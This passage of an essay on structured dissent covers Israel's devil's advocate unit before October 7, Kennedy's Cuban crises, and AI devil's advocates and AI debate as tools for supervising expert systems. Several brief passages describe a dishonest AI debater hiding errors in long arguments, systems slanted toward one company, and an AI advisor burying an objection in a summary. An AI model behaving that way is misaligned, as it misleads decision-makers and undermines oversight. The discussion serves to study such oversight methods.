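Israel also responded to the 1973 war by creating a unit, Ipcha Mistabra (roughly "the opposite is true"), to challenge its military intelligence. In September 2023 most of Israel's security establishment thought Hamas was deterred, but the unit's head disagreed.

The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit warned four times in September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, spoke at an annual assessment meeting on September 26, and repeated his case in front of the head of military intelligence on September 27, ten days before Hamas attacked.

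This account comes from a letter he wrote that December, when he had a strong reason to stress his foresight, but many recipients of the notes could have contradicted him. A unit whose job is to disagree will also sometimes be right by luck. Outsiders cannot judge how much attention these warnings deserved without a list of the unit's other warnings.

He argued mainly from motive. He thought Hamas wanted to disrupt Israel's growing ties with Saudi Arabia and feared a revival of its rival, the Palestinian Authority. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) recounts that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas attack plan in April 2022 and dismissed it as too ambitious. Soldiers watching the border later reported that Hamas was rehearsing such an attack. It is unclear whether the unit's head knew of the plan or these reports, but his warning would have been much harder to dismiss if it had included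 this more specific evidence.

The unit had also lost standing. Bar (2024), a former Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *7 October* that the army had reduced the unit's staff and lowered its commander's rank. *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that only a handful of people remained. A book reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* says that the unit's job is bound to upset colleagues whose cooperation it needs. The book, written with access to internal documents, found that the unit worked better when the head of military intelligence trusted its commander.

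A larger unit might not have been enough. *Bringing Politics Back In* argues that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discounted warnings of war that conflicted with his political priorities, and that no reorganization can fix this. Bar adds that politicians blocked intelligence chiefs from briefing the security cabinet on a separate warning in March 2023. The Hoover Institution blames officials as well as politicians, because both had held the same mistaken assumptions for years. On either view, the dissenters failed to make the people in charge reconsider, even though they could reach them.

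### Kennedy's two Cuban crises

John F. Kennedy is the usual example of a leader helped by rival advisors. In April 1961 he approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. His aide Arthur Schlesinger had opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings. In October 1962, after the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy's advisors split into groups, wrote rival plans for an air strike and a blockade, and criticized each other's drafts. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. The psychologist Irving Janis made the contrast famous in his 1972 book on "groupthink", the tendency of close groups to value agreement over realism.

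Later evidence complicates the contrast. In 1961 the CIA officers who promoted the Bay of Pigs invasion were also the main judges of its chances, and they kept the agency's intelligence analysts out of the planning. The problem was therefore control of information as well as politeness. The psychologist Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy's political calculations explained more than groupthink did, since canceling the operation would have made him look weak on communism.

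The 1962 debates were real, but Kennedy did not simply follow the best argument. Recordings of the meetings, which the historian Sheldon Stern studied closely, show Kennedy resisting military action that many of his advisors favored. He settled the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Only a few advisors knew about the promise, and most of the group had argued against such a trade. The debate probably helped by delaying an air strike and developing the blockade as an alternative, but Kennedy, who chaired it, was already looking for a way to avoid war.

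### An AI system as the dissenter

A leader can ask an AI system to play devil's advocate at any hour, and the system has no career to risk by disagreeing. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions with a recommendation from one AI system while a language model argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority. The version that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on the AI's recommendation, and it did not make the task feel like much more work.

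Nemeth's findings suggest a limit, because everyone knows that an AI system told to disagree is playing a role. But assigning the role may reduce the system's bias, since the models Pradhan and colleagues tested hardly showed their own preferences when arguing an assigned side. The energy minister may therefore get a fairer case against the gas plant by asking for one than by asking the same system what she should do. She should treat that case as a lawyer's argument, not as a sign that the system has doubts.

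In a more ambitious design, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less expert person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems with more expertise than their users. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so an honest debater would usually win.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. A minister with a 400-page file is in a similar position to the judges, and software could check quotations from the file in the same way. But a story usually contains the answer to a question about it, while a file on a power line may not contain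 the line's true future cost.

The 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on a more political subject. People with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims after hearing either two AI systems on opposite sides or a single AI advisor. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with the single advisor, but the gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views and only 5% for skeptics. Debate therefore helped less when people's existing beliefs were more often wrong, which suggests it may offer less protection to a leader committed to a mistaken policy.

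A dishonest debater can also construct an argument so long that its opponent knows it contains an error but cannot find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that this form of debate would work in a minister's office.

### When a second AI system adds little

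A second system that reads only the first system's summary cannot discover a memo that the summary left out. It also adds little if it sees the first system's answer before giving its own, since it may simply agree. Having the systems discuss their answers doesn't guarantee better ones either. Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues found in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that when several models discuss a question, most of the gain in accuracy comes from taking a majority vote, not from the discussion.

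Similar models also make similar mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and six of their ten errors are the same, so they disagree on eight questions. A minister who investigates all eight can catch four of the first system's errors, but will miss the other six because both systems give the same wrong answer. If someone has slanted both systems toward the same company, the shared errors are likely to include the ones that matter most.

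A second system is more useful if it comes from another company, reads the original documents, and gives its answer before it receives the first system's recommendation. The minister's staff should word the question themselves, because the first system's wording may already exclude the best option.

### A leader with twenty minutes

Full multiple advocacy rarely suits leaders who have little time. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) found that the method had helped governments uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied it unevenly, which makes it hard to evaluate. It also needs a skilled manager, who can become a gatekeeper.

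A smaller version would suit most important decisions better. The minister could ask one person who sincerely opposes the recommendation to write a page based on the original file. For the gas plant, this might be an official who has argued for the power line. The opponent can be useful even when wrong. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three were given a hiring problem they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that began with disagreement solved it more often than groups that began in agreement, even when no member had started with the right answer.

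AI could make it easier to help advocates who have fewer resources, which George wanted the manager to do. An official with no staff can now use an AI system to search the file and prepare a case against a large department. The official must still check the result and believe it. For the few decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as a war or a large dam, a temporary red team with full access to the evidence is worth the extra time.

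The page of objections has to reach the minister without passing through the AI advisor it might contradict. If that system summarizes her mail, it could reduce a serious objection to one line under "other views". She should read the page before the recommendation and write a sentence in reply. She can still reject it, but her reply would give an auditor a record of what she knew and why she went ahead. If she stops asking for the page, her staff will at least know that nobody is challenging the advice any more.
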